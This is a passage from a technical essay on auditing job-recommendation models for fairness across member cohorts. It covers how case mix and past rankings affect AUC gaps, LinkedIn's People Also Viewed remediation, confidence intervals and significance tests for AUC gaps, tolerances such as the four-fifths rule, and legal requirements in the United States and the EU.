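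By analogy, a job platform that counted unseen jobs as rejected would do the most harm when it hid good jobs from a cohort that would often have applied for them. The analogy is loose because Chang and colleagues assumed that a patient's features fully determine whether they are ill, whereas two members with identical profiles can respond differently to a job. STAR avoids counting unseen jobs as rejected, because its skips and dismissals come from jobs that LinkedIn had displayed. But a model trained on them still learns little about the kinds of job that a cohort never saw.

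A platform can show a few members jobs from outside their usual rankings. If the model ranks these jobs badly for one cohort and improves after training on the responses, past rankings are a likely cause of that cohort's lower AUC. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose this kind of exploration for ranking people, but they warn that its results can be ambiguous. If a group's share of recommendations stops rising, the share may have reached its true level, or the model may be unable to learn from the new examples.

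### Case mix

The last cause is the makeup of a cohort's examples, or its case mix. In an invented example, all members apply for 20% of the suitable jobs they see and 2% of the unsuitable ones. The model correctly scores these jobs 0.20 and 0.02. Nothing in the data indicates which suitable jobs a member will apply for, so no model could do better.

| 1,000 jobs shown to each cohort | Suitable (applications) | Unsuitable (applications) | AUC |
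|---|---|---|---|
| Casual seekers | 500 (100) | 500 (10) | 0.73 |
| Urgent seekers | 900 (180) | 100 (2) | 0.55 |

Among urgent seekers, 87% of the pairs of applied and skipped jobs have tied scores, usually because both jobs are suitable. Among casual seekers, 46% of pairs are tied. The urgent seekers' AUC is barely better than chance, yet they see more suitable jobs and find more jobs to apply for than casual seekers do. The platform could raise the urgent seekers' AUC to 0.73 by replacing 400 of their suitable jobs with unsuitable ones.

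Past rankings can affect a cohort's AUC by changing the mix of jobs its members see. As the retrieval stage gets better at removing bad jobs for a cohort, the remaining jobs become harder to separate, so this improvement could lower the cohort's AUC. Engineers can test for this by comparing the spread of scores in each cohort and checking whether the AUC gap disappears among members who saw a similar mix of jobs.

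Case mix also affects comparisons with the overall AUC. In the earlier example where both cohorts fell below the overall figure, urgent members supplied 80% of the applications and 30% of the skips. A model that used only whether a member was urgent would have an overall AUC of 0.75 but an AUC of 0.5 in each cohort, because it could tell frequent appliers from rare ones but couldn't rank jobs for any member. Splitting the data by urgency removes the comparisons between frequent and rare appliers that raise the overall AUC. Splitting it by gender removes far fewer of them if women and men apply at similar rates, so urgency cohorts are more likely than gender cohorts to fail a check against the overall AUC.

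### Reweighting the population to match a cohort

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that engineers should expect performance gaps between groups. They use causal diagrams to describe how groups might differ, and consider the best possible model trained on plentiful, representative data. In every case they study, even this model may perform better for one group than another.

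Two of their cases fit job search well. In a covariate shift, cohorts have different features, but people with the same features respond alike. The urgent and casual seekers above are an example, since both apply for 20% of suitable jobs. In an outcome shift, cohorts have the same features but respond differently. For instance, women and men might see the same jobs but apply for those with night shifts at different rates.

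A third case combines these two. The remaining cases suit medicine better, because they assume that the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. One is label shift, where a disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both. A model that doesn't use group membership then has the same AUC in each group, because AUC doesn't depend on how common positives are.

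To find out how much of a gap comes from differences in features, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population until it resembles the cohort:

1. Choose what to match, such as the features of the jobs shown.
2. Train a second model to estimate, from those features, the probability that an example belongs to the cohort.
3. Weight every example in the population by that probability.
4. Calculate the weighted AUC and subtract it from the cohort's own AUC.

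In the example above, urgent seekers were shown 900 of the two cohorts' 1,400 suitable jobs, so each suitable job gets a weight of 900/1,400, or 0.64. They were shown 100 of the 600 unsuitable jobs, so each unsuitable job gets a weight of 100/600, or 0.17. Weighting lowers the population's AUC from 0.65 to 0.55, the same as the urgent seekers' AUC, so case mix explains the whole 0.10 difference. If the urgent seekers' AUC had been 0.50, the remaining 0.05 would need another explanation.

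These weights always lie between 0 and 1, whereas the more familiar method of dividing by the probability can give a few unusual examples very large weights. The drawback of these weights is that the population includes the cohort itself. If half the members are women, the method compares women partly with women, which makes a real fault look smaller.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 50,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples for each case. Matching on features accounted for differences in AUC under a covariate shift, as expected from the theory. It generally failed to do so in the other cases, except when the groups' features hardly overlapped. Adding group membership to the model's inputs generally improved its predictions in those other cases, but not under a covariate shift. A platform can therefore also test whether adding cohort membership improves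 its model's predictions. If it does, the cohorts probably respond differently to similar jobs.

They also used Californian census data, for which nobody knows the true causal structure. One model predicted which of about 950,000 people earned over $50,000, and matching on features explained much of the variation in its performance across racial and ethnic groups. A second model predicted which of about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. Matching explained much less of the variation for this model, and adding race and ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group. A check that treated all gaps as case mix would have been misleading for the second model.

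### When equal AUCs are a bad sign

If the best possible AUCs differ between cohorts, a model with equal AUCs must fall below the best possible AUC for at least one of them. In the example, the model could equalise the AUCs by scoring enough of the casual seekers' jobs at random to lower their AUC to 0.55. Chen and colleagues similarly prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to equalise their error rates unless it gets new information or makes some of its predictions worse.

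*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that a model whose AUC falls to chance in every group would have almost no AUC gap but would be clinically useless. Engineers can detect this from each group's AUC, which is another reason to publish those AUCs along with the gap.

Selection bias is harder to handle because it can invalidate both the original comparison and the reweighted one. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model for the recorded data remains valid for the full population if recording depends only on the features and group membership that the model uses. This is mildly reassuring about past rankings, because they choose jobs largely by features that the new model also has. The result does not hold when recording depends on the outcome together with features or group membership. In one of their simulations, the data kept 80% of negative examples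 in both groups, but 50% of positives in one group and 25% in the other.

That simulation would leave the expected within-cohort AUC unchanged, because it removes a random half of a cohort's applications. AUC would change if the missing applications were for jobs that the model ranked badly, as can happen when members give up on the site after a month of poor recommendations. The women in the earlier example who never became urgent are a similar case. Reweighting the members who remain can't make up for the missing ones, so the platform needs outside evidence, such as a survey of people who stopped using the site.

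### The case against adjustment

A cohort can get worse rankings than another even when case mix fully explains the AUC gap between them. Suppose a model's average AUC is 0.70 for members seeking part-time work and 0.85 for those seeking full-time work, whatever their gender. If 60% of women and 20% of men want part-time work, the averages are 0.76 for women and 0.82 for men. Comparing women and men who want the same working hours removes the gap. But women still get worse-ordered lists on average, and the platform might be able to fix that by ranking part-time jobs better.

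Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, discuss a similar case in face recognition. If a system works badly for hairstyles that are more common among women, they consider it reasonable to attribute the gap to gender, because hairstyle and gender really are linked. Information about hairstyle helps engineers find the cause, but it doesn't make the system work better for those women.

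Holding a factor constant can also hide a gap that exists only at other values of the factor. Poor lighting worsens face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, so a test in good light would miss the difference. Barocas and colleagues prefer to report results for each combination of group and factor. A job platform would then publish separate AUCs for women and men seeking part-time work and for women and men seeking full-time work.

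Pfohl and colleagues concede that, under a covariate shift, even a terrible model passes after matching on features, as long as it doesn't use group membership. Matching can't distinguish part-time jobs that are inherently hard to rank from part-time jobs that the engineers neglected. The paper therefore recommends matching as a supplement to the ordinary comparison.

The objection is especially strong when a platform matches cohorts on the jobs it showed them, because it chose those jobs. If it showed women mostly jobs that are hard to rank, it would be using its earlier decisions to excuse its present results. The unadjusted gap is the better starting point for judging whether cohorts get comparable service, and the adjusted gap is more useful for finding out why they don't. But even an unadjusted AUC gap is weak evidence of worse service, since the urgent seekers had a lower AUC but a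 better jobs page. The platform also needs to count how many suitable jobs each cohort sees.

### LinkedIn's analysis of People Also Viewed

LinkedIn has published one detailed search for the cause of a gap, in its 2023 study of People Also Viewed, the panel that suggests further profiles. The gap was in predictive parity, meaning that women and men suggested in the panel had different average outcomes at the same score. This differs from an AUC gap among viewers, but LinkedIn's framework requires a root-cause analysis for both.

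Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues first considered whether the data had too few examples of women. This was unlikely to be the cause, because women made up 45% of the people recommended. They then looked for model features that were irrelevant to the task, which LinkedIn's rules require engineers to remove even if performance drops, and found none.

The researchers then built the decision tree described earlier, which had gender among its top splits. They measured error as the actual outcome minus the predicted one, and it was generally higher for groups of women than for groups of men. They did not establish why contact with women led to connections more often than the model predicted.

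A diagnostic method can also give a wrong answer without warning. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a method for identifying why a medical model performed unequally, using synthetic patients so that they knew the true cause. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong list of proxies for group membership, it recognised none of the 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and it produced no warning.

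LinkedIn's researchers next looked for a remedy that didn't use gender. They reasoned that the model might lack a feature through which gender affected the outcome. If women's profiles attracted more clicks, for example, adding the probability of a click might remove the need to know a person's gender. They tried a large set of common LinkedIn features, two automated methods for selecting among them, and better estimates for missing values. For comparison, they tested remedies that used gender.

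| Remedy | Uses gender as an input or correction | AUC | Predictive-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.651 | 13.3% |
| Fill missing values with overall averages | No | 0.648 | 13.2% |
| Add the large feature set | No | 0.668 | 13.1% |
| Select features by causal effect | No | 0.652 | 11.8% |
| Select features by shifts in predictions | No | 0.655 | 10.7% |
| Fill missing values with averages for each gender | Yes | 0.650 | 8.4% |
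| Add the large feature set and gender | Yes | 0.668 | 4.6% |
| Add gender | Yes | 0.650 | 2.8% |
| Correct the final scores by gender | Yes | 0.663 | 0% |

The large feature set gave the model one of its best AUCs but barely reduced the gap, while adding only gender removed most of the gap and left the AUC about the same. A platform that monitored only overall AUC would therefore have had no reason to add gender. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concluded that using gender was justified as a last resort, and chose to correct the final scores by adjusting each gender's scores until they match that gender's average outcomes.

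This remedy would probably not raise a low AUC within a cohort. As long as the correction keeps higher scores higher within each gender, it can change how women rank against men, but not how women rank against other women or men against other men. To raise the AUC within a cohort, a platform would have to fix the data, features or labels.

In a live test, the correction reduced the parity gap and increased total actions, such as clicks, on the recommended profiles by 2%. The researchers worried that greater visibility might expose women to more unwanted contact, so they also compared women's responses to viewers who had the corrected model and viewers who had the old one. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests from the first group and 20.3% from the second. They replied to slightly fewer messages from the first group (30.6% against 31.3%) and reported unwanted requests at almost the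 same rate (4.6 against 4.7 per 100,000).

The researchers considered the small drop in replies tolerable and found no unintended harm to women. They report in an appendix, but don't discuss in the main text, that men's reports of unwanted requests rose from 8.3 to 9.2 per 100,000. They give no margins of error for these rates, and rates of such rare events vary a lot by chance. The same woman could also appear with a corrected score to one viewer and an uncorrected score to another, so the two groups of viewers were not fully separate. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the comparison as a rough guide.

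## How large a gap is acceptable

Suppose a platform finds an AUC of 0.83 for men and 0.80 for women. The gap might be due to chance, because another sample of applications would give slightly different figures. Even a real gap might be too small to affect anyone's job search. Statistical tests can show how easily chance could produce such a gap, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

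### The margin of error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper includes a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which measures how much the figure would typically vary from sample to sample:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₊ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₋ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₊ × *n*₋)

Here *A* is the AUC, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of applied and skipped jobs. *Q*₁ is the probability that two random applied jobs both outscore the same skipped job, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one applied job outscores two random skipped jobs. Hanley and McNeil approximate these as *A* / (2 − *A*) and 2*A*² / (1 + *A*).

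For a cohort with an AUC of 0.85, 100 applications and 1,600 skips, *Q*₁ is 0.739, *Q*₂ is 0.781 and the standard error is 0.0244. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or ±0.048, so the true AUC could plausibly be between 0.80 and 0.90. With 100 times as much data, the interval shrinks to ±0.005.

The number of applications limits the precision far more than the number of skips. Ten times as many applications would narrow the first interval to ±0.016, but the same increase in skips would barely change it. In an earlier case, women urgently seeking work in the top seniority band of a small region supplied only 16 applications among 270 examples, so an AUC of 0.85 for them would have an interval of ±0.12.

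The standard error of the AUC gap between two separate cohorts is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If each cohort has 100 applications, it is 0.035, and only a gap above 0.068 is statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time if the true AUCs were equal. If each has 10,000 applications, a gap of 0.007 is enough.

LinkedIn's largest cohorts are far bigger than that. If women and men each supplied half of STAR's 30 million test examples, and one example in 17 was an application, a gap of 0.001 would be significant by this formula. Almost any difference between women and men would then be significant, so only its size would be worth discussing.

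### DeLong's test and permutation tests

The approximations for *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ assume that scores follow a particular pattern. DeLong's test, a common alternative, estimates the standard error from the scores themselves. For each applied job, it calculates the share of skipped jobs that the applied job outscores. For each skipped job, it calculates the share of applied jobs that outscore it. The squared standard error is then:

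SE² = (variance of the applied jobs' shares) / *n*₊ + (variance of the skipped jobs' shares) / *n*₋

In the earlier list of seven jobs, the three applied jobs have shares of 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the four skipped jobs have shares of 0.33, 1, 1 and 1. The AUC is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.19, so seven jobs are far too few to evaluate the model. To compare two cohorts, an engineer divides the gap between their AUCs by its combined standard error and treats a result above 1.96 as significant.

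Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used this test on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. An algorithm sorted 22,281 test images into 15 subgroups, and the researchers compared each subgroup with all the remaining images. The AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, but the paper reports a significant difference for only one subgroup. That count looks too low, because another subgroup had an AUC of 0.79 ± 0.02, against 0.86 ± 0.01 for the whole set, and that gap is well beyond what chance would produce. Readers can spot the problem because the paper gives an interval for every subgroup.

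A permutation test needs no formula for the standard error. An engineer pools the rows for women and men, shuffles the gender labels, recalculates the gap and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the gaps from shuffled labels, it counts as significant.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at LinkedIn, explain in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* why this simple version can go wrong. One of their main examples is comparing AUCs between two groups. Shuffling makes the cohorts alike in every respect, including how often their members apply, so it tests whether the cohorts are identical, when the engineer only wants to know whether their AUCs are equal. Urgent and casual seekers apply at very different rates, so the shuffled gaps can vary more or less than the real one would. The test then gives false alarms too often or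 too rarely.

The remedy is to divide every gap, whether from the real or the shuffled data, by its own standard error before comparing them. In one simulation, a classifier missed 10% of positive cases in each of two groups, but 80% of one group's cases were positive and 20% of the other's. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. The simple permutation test did so 12% of the time, a basic bootstrap (which redraws the data at random to estimate the uncertainty) 11%, and the corrected permutation test 5%.

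LinkedIn therefore had a suitable test five years before the STAR paper. Liu and colleagues tested all of STAR's reported live results for significance but mention no such tests for its cohorts.

### Many rows from one member

These methods treat every row as independent evidence, and DiCiccio and colleagues' bootstrap resamples individual records. On a job site, however, one member may supply dozens of rows. If the model misinterprets a woman's profile, it probably scores all the jobs she applied for too low, so her tenth application adds little new information about how well the model serves women.

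Suppose the 100 applications in the first example came from ten members who made ten each. In the extreme case where each member's rows repeat one another, the cohort effectively has ten applications, and the interval widens from ±0.048 to ±0.15. Most real cases fall between these two widths.

To calculate a confidence interval for a cohort's AUC, an engineer needs to resample members and keep each member's rows together. For a cohort of 5,000 members, the engineer draws 5,000 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the AUC from all their rows. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the AUCs form the interval. A permutation test also needs to shuffle gender labels between members, so that all of a member's rows have the same label.

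This is simpler with per-member AUC because each member has one value. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.3 across 10,000 members, the standard error of their average is 0.3 / √10,000, or 0.003, and the interval is ±0.006.

### Testing hundreds of cohorts

The earlier example of fully crossed cohorts had 300 cells. If the model serves all of them equally well and the platform tests each at the 5% level, the platform should expect 300 × 0.05 = 15 false alarms. Engineers could spend weeks looking for causes of gaps that don't exist.

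The Bonferroni correction, which Bissoto and colleagues used, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 300 tests, a gap is significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.017% of the time. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses some real problems. For two cohorts with 100 applications each, the smallest significant gap rises from 0.068 to 0.13.

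The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged cells. An engineer sorts the 300 p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. She compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/300, the next with 0.05 × 2/300, and so on, then flags every cell up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. This suits a search for cells that deserve a closer look, where missing a badly served group is worse than checking one that turns out to be fine.

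Noise also distorts any single figure that summarizes the gaps. If all 300 cells had a true AUC of 0.85 and 100 applications each, chance alone would put the best cell about 0.14 above the worst. The expected gap would be 0.08 with ten cells and 0.03 with two. A platform that added more cohorts to its check would therefore look less fair.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common summaries of group differences all have this upward bias, which is worst when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they can calculate it exactly:

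expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Suppose the 300 measured AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.030, so their variance is 0.0009, and their average squared standard error is 0.0006. Subtracting the squared error from the measured variance leaves a true variance of 0.0003, or a true standard deviation of 0.017. Chance accounts for two-thirds of the measured variance.

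A simple bootstrap does not remove the bias, because each resample adds a second layer of noise to already noisy figures. Lum and colleagues subtract both layers. When they did this for a model that predicts income from census data, group differences that had seemed significant no longer were. They also found that LiFT, LinkedIn's open-source fairness toolkit, summarised group differences without estimating their uncertainty. They warn that leaving out small groups to avoid the noise, as some auditors do, can further marginalise the people in those groups.

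### Showing that a gap is small

A test that finds no significant gap does not show that the cohorts are equal. If two cohorts have 100 applications each and the true gap is 0.05, the usual test will miss it about 70% of the time. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit's output looks the same when no disparity exists and when a subgroup was too small for the test to find one. In their synthetic medical data, the size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often it reached significance (0.56 across 15 patient traits). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could have detected for that trait raised the correlation to 0.78.

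An equivalence test requires the platform to show that the gap is within the tolerance. The starting assumption is that the gap exceeds the tolerance, and a cohort passes only if the data rule that out. This means the 90% confidence interval for the gap has to lie entirely within the tolerance on both sides of zero. The table applies a tolerance of 0.03 to four invented results, using the standard errors calculated above.

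| Measured gap | Applications per cohort | 90% interval | Significant gap? | Shown to be within 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.05 to 0.07 | No | No |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.004 to 0.016 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 | 100 | −0.01 to 0.11 | No | No |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.044 to 0.056 | Yes | No |

A platform that checked only for statistically significant gaps would flag a harmless gap of 0.01 in the large cohorts and accept a gap of 0.05 in the small ones. It could also pass more of its fairness checks by collecting less data.

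Small cohorts can hardly ever pass an equivalence test. With a tolerance of 0.02, each of two cohorts needs about 800 applications even if the measured gap is zero. Sixteen applications are too few to show whether the model is fair to a cohort, so the sensible verdict is "unknown", along with a plan to collect more data. If the platform claims only that every cohort is within the tolerance, and requires each to pass its own equivalence test, it needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the claim.

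### Floors, bands and rules against losses

An equivalence test needs a tolerance and a reference point to measure it from. LinkedIn's 2023 framework uses an absolute floor, and the STAR passage uses an undefined range around a baseline. A platform could also require that a new model leave no cohort worse off than the old model did.

The choice of rule can change which model is acceptable. P and Q, the two invented models compared earlier, both meet a floor of 0.80. If no cohort may be more than 0.025 below the overall AUC, Q passes but P fails because its AUC for entry-level members is too low. If no cohort may lose accuracy, P passes but Q fails because its accuracy drops for senior members.

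A floor protects people from a product that doesn't work for them, and it never penalises a platform for serving another group better. But it permits any amount of inequality above the floor. The floor is also hard to set, because AUC depends so much on which jobs the test includes. Liu and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.6886, from the language model in STAR before tuning, as below their threshold for acceptable performance, but they do not give the threshold, and it applied to the model as a whole.

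Keeping each group's results within a band around a baseline comes closest to comparable service. But a platform can meet this standard by making service worse for the best-served group, and a well-served group can fall outside the band because of the mix of cases in it.

A rule against losses is the easiest to defend to members, since nobody loses from an update, but it leaves existing gaps in place. It also needs a margin for noise, and small losses within that margin can add up. If each new model may be 0.02 worse for a cohort than the last, five updates could leave that cohort 0.10 worse off. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference would prevent this.

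### Where published tolerances come from

Two studies from 2026, both in medicine, give numbers for an acceptable gap. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, Adisa (2026) accepts an AUC gap of up to 0.05 between patient groups. The model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and Adisa compared 16 groups defined by ethnicity, age, gender and insurance. The largest gap was 0.030, between patients on Medicaid (0.678) and those with "other" insurance (0.708), so every group passed.

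Adisa does not explain the choice of 0.05, which is generous for this model. The model's overall AUC is 0.689, only 0.189 better than chance, so a group could lose more than a quarter of that advantage and still pass. The data also don't quite support the conclusion about insurance, because only 1,737 test patients had other insurance. If both groups have the overall readmission rate of 18%, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 90% interval of roughly −0.001 to 0.061 for the gap, so the true gap could be zero or could exceed 0.05.

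*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* uses 0.02 as a limit on a different quantity, the loss in overall AUC. Its researchers tried several ways of reducing the AUC gap between groups of patients, and accepted a method only if it narrowed the gap and lowered overall AUC by no more than 0.02. On images of skin lesions, this ruled out the method that left the smallest gap. They leave a stricter rule, under which no group's AUC may fall by more than 0.02, to future work.

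The researchers fixed their margin in advance and wanted it to be at least as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so that noise alone would not decide the result. This is a good principle, but the study doesn't quite follow it on chest X-rays, where the AUCs varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The researchers also call the margin a convention and advise anyone deploying a model to set their own with experts in the field.

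Neither number transfers easily to job matching, where LinkedIn's own results are a better guide. The language-model embeddings added 0.0042 to the AUC of STAR's graph network. The engineers considered this gain worthwhile even though training took 43% longer and needed about twice the memory. A tolerance of 0.02 is almost five times that gain, and 0.05 is about twelve times. In a series of experiments, Liu and colleagues also raised the AUC by 0.0255, from 0.8215 to 0.8470, by enlarging the network, changing its design and more than tripling its training data. A cohort that trailed by 0.05 would be behind by about twice that amount.

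The same gap looks smaller from a member's point of view. At a per-member AUC of 0.85, a job she would apply for ranks below an average of 15 of every 100 jobs she would skip, compared with 20 at an AUC of 0.80. On a page with 16 jobs she would skip, the difference is less than one extra job to scroll past, on average, to reach each job she would apply for. But a gap too small for one member to notice can still add up to many missed applications across millions of members.

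If a platform considers a gain of 0.004 worth a costly upgrade, it can't easily dismiss a shortfall of 0.02 for women as negligible. This comparison is rough, because a gap between cohorts can have causes that no upgrade would remove, but it supports a tolerance of perhaps 0.01 for large protected cohorts. Any larger gap should be investigated, not automatically treated as unfair. The platform should set its tolerance before seeing the results, since almost any gap can look acceptable afterwards.

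### The four-fifths rule

American employment practice has a numerical tolerance, but it applies to selection rates, the share of each group that an employer selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, and the employer may have to show that its procedure is related to the job.

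Applying the four-fifths rule to AUC would be a mistake. Ratios suit selection rates because those start at zero, but a model that ranks jobs at random already has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.68 for women and 0.85 for men gives a ratio of exactly 0.8, so a gap of 0.17 would pass. A model with an AUC of 0.50 for women and 0.60 for men would also pass, with a ratio of 0.83, although it ranks women's jobs no better than chance.

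In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) extend the four-fifths rule "by analogy" to nDCG, so a ranking needs a score of at least 0.80 to pass. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates, made versions with different traits such as age or gender, and ranked them against five jobs. They grade the result on each measure as pass, investigate or fail.

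But that nDCG score is not a ratio between groups, and the check gave a borderline result for the neutral résumés used as the baseline. Those résumés cannot be at a disadvantage relative to themselves, so the check was evidently measuring how hard the ranking task was. The researchers are open about where their other limits came from, and most are policy choices they fixed in advance. They set no limit for AUC.

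### Local Law 144 and scoring rates

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, requires reporting of impact ratios but sets no minimum that a tool must meet. Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores people without selecting them, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median.

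Impact ratios and AUCs can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. In the earlier example with eight members, the model scored every man above every woman, so all four men are above the median and none of the women are. The women's impact ratio is therefore zero, but the AUC is 0.75 for both groups. Random scores would give impact ratios near 1 and an AUC of 0.5.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) report both measures for the same models in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. They used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs and counted a candidate as successful after an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. They compared nine general language models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data, and treated any score at or above a model's median as a selection. The table shows five of the ten models, with the overall AUC and the lowest impact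 ratio for any group.

| Model | AUC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that a hiring model can be both accurate and fair. The results for Match Score support this, but those for the other models show that AUC is a poor guide to impact ratios. GPT-4o and o3-mini have the same AUC but very different ratios for race, and DeepSeek R1 has the best ratio for race of the nine language models despite one of the lowest AUCs. GPT-4o also selects women and men at almost the same rate, but its impact ratio for race is below four-fifths. The study reports no AUCs by cohort, so it can't show whether they would have revealed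 any of these problems.

All the researchers work for Eightfold.ai, which owns Match Score, and the data come from the company's own bias audit. If recruiters saw Match Scores when deciding whom to interview, the labels would favour that model. The general models had no training on hiring data, and newer versions have replaced them.

The paper gives Match Score's AUC as 0.85 ± 0.004 and describes this as a 95% interval from Hanley and McNeil's method. For 10,000 pairs, that formula gives a 95% interval of at least ±0.007, so the published figure looks like a single standard error. Match Score's lead over the language models is far too large for this to matter, but the uncertainty in the impact ratios does matter. GPT-4o's ratio for race is 0.774 ± 0.071, so the true value could be above or below 0.8. The lowest of 14 combined ratios also tends to look worse than it is, for the reason Lum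 and colleagues give.

### Legal requirements in the United States and the European Union

American rules on selection rates mostly apply once someone is a candidate. The Uniform Guidelines cover procedures that employers use to make employment decisions, and they expressly exclude recruitment practices. New York City's 2023 rules for Local Law 144 define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. An accountant reading her jobs page has not yet applied for one, so neither the four-fifths rule nor the city's audit requirement applies to the ranking she sees. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is broader and also prohibits employment agencies from discriminating when they refer people for jobs, but it contains no numerical test of accuracy.

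Other states have been adding rules. Yashwant and colleagues name a 2026 Colorado statute on automated decision-making technology and California's regulations under its consumer privacy law. They note that each has its own list of protected traits, audit schedule and disclosure duties. The four-fifths rule is the only limit in their table of thresholds that they trace to American law.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering the jobs page. It classes AI for recruitment and selection as high-risk, and its examples include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A promoted job that LinkedIn shows to selected members fits the first example well. It is less clear whether unpaid listings do, although Kumar, Grosz and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain*, describe job recommenders in general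 as systems for ranking job advertisements. They also stress that ordinary discrimination law applies to hiring whether or not an algorithm is involved.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amending regulation postpones the duties for recruitment systems and other stand-alone high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties themselves, on risk management, data governance and human oversight, are unchanged. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

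Even then, the Act will set no limit on how far AUC may differ between groups. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for specific groups of people. Providers could do this with a table of AUCs by cohort, with intervals, but the Act leaves them to choose the measure and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

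## When accurate predictions steer groups towards different jobs

A model can have the same AUC for men and women and still recommend better-paid jobs to men than to equally qualified women. Systematically recommending different jobs to groups with similar qualifications is called steering, and a model can do it even when all its predictions are correct.

### Two perfect AUCs and a pay gap

Suppose women and men with the same accounting qualifications see the same ten jobs, all of which they could do. Five are senior posts paying $60,000 and five are ordinary posts paying $50,000. Each man applies for three senior posts and one ordinary post, while each woman applies for one senior post and three ordinary posts. The model predicts every application correctly, giving a score of 1 to the jobs each person applies for and 0 to the others.

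| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 1 |
| nDCG | 1 | 1 |
| Senior posts in the top four | 1 | 3 |
| Average pay of the top four | $52,500 | $57,500 |

The cross-cohort measures miss the gap too. xAUC is 1 in both directions, and predictive parity holds because everyone applies for the jobs scored 1 and nobody applies for the rest. Selection rates reveal the gap only if the platform calculates them separately for senior posts. The model puts 60% of the senior posts in men's top four and 20% in women's, an impact ratio of 0.33. Across all ten jobs, the rate is 40% for both genders.

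Whether the women are getting equal service depends on why they applied for fewer senior posts. They may want something the ordinary posts offer, such as shorter hours or a shorter commute. In that case the model serves them well, and a platform that ranked senior posts higher for them would be treating their choices as mistakes.

But the women may also have held back because they expected a rejection or because the adverts put them off. *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* cites research showing that explicitly gendered wording discourages even qualified people of the other gender from applying. Or the women may have seen few senior posts. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, warn that a recommender can make women and men appear to choose stereotypical jobs when they are just seeing different ones.

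The platform's records can partly separate these explanations. Each woman skipped four senior posts, so an earlier model can't have shown the women only one. But the records look the same whether a woman skipped a job because she didn't want it or because she thought she had no chance.

### LinkedIn's account of its own model

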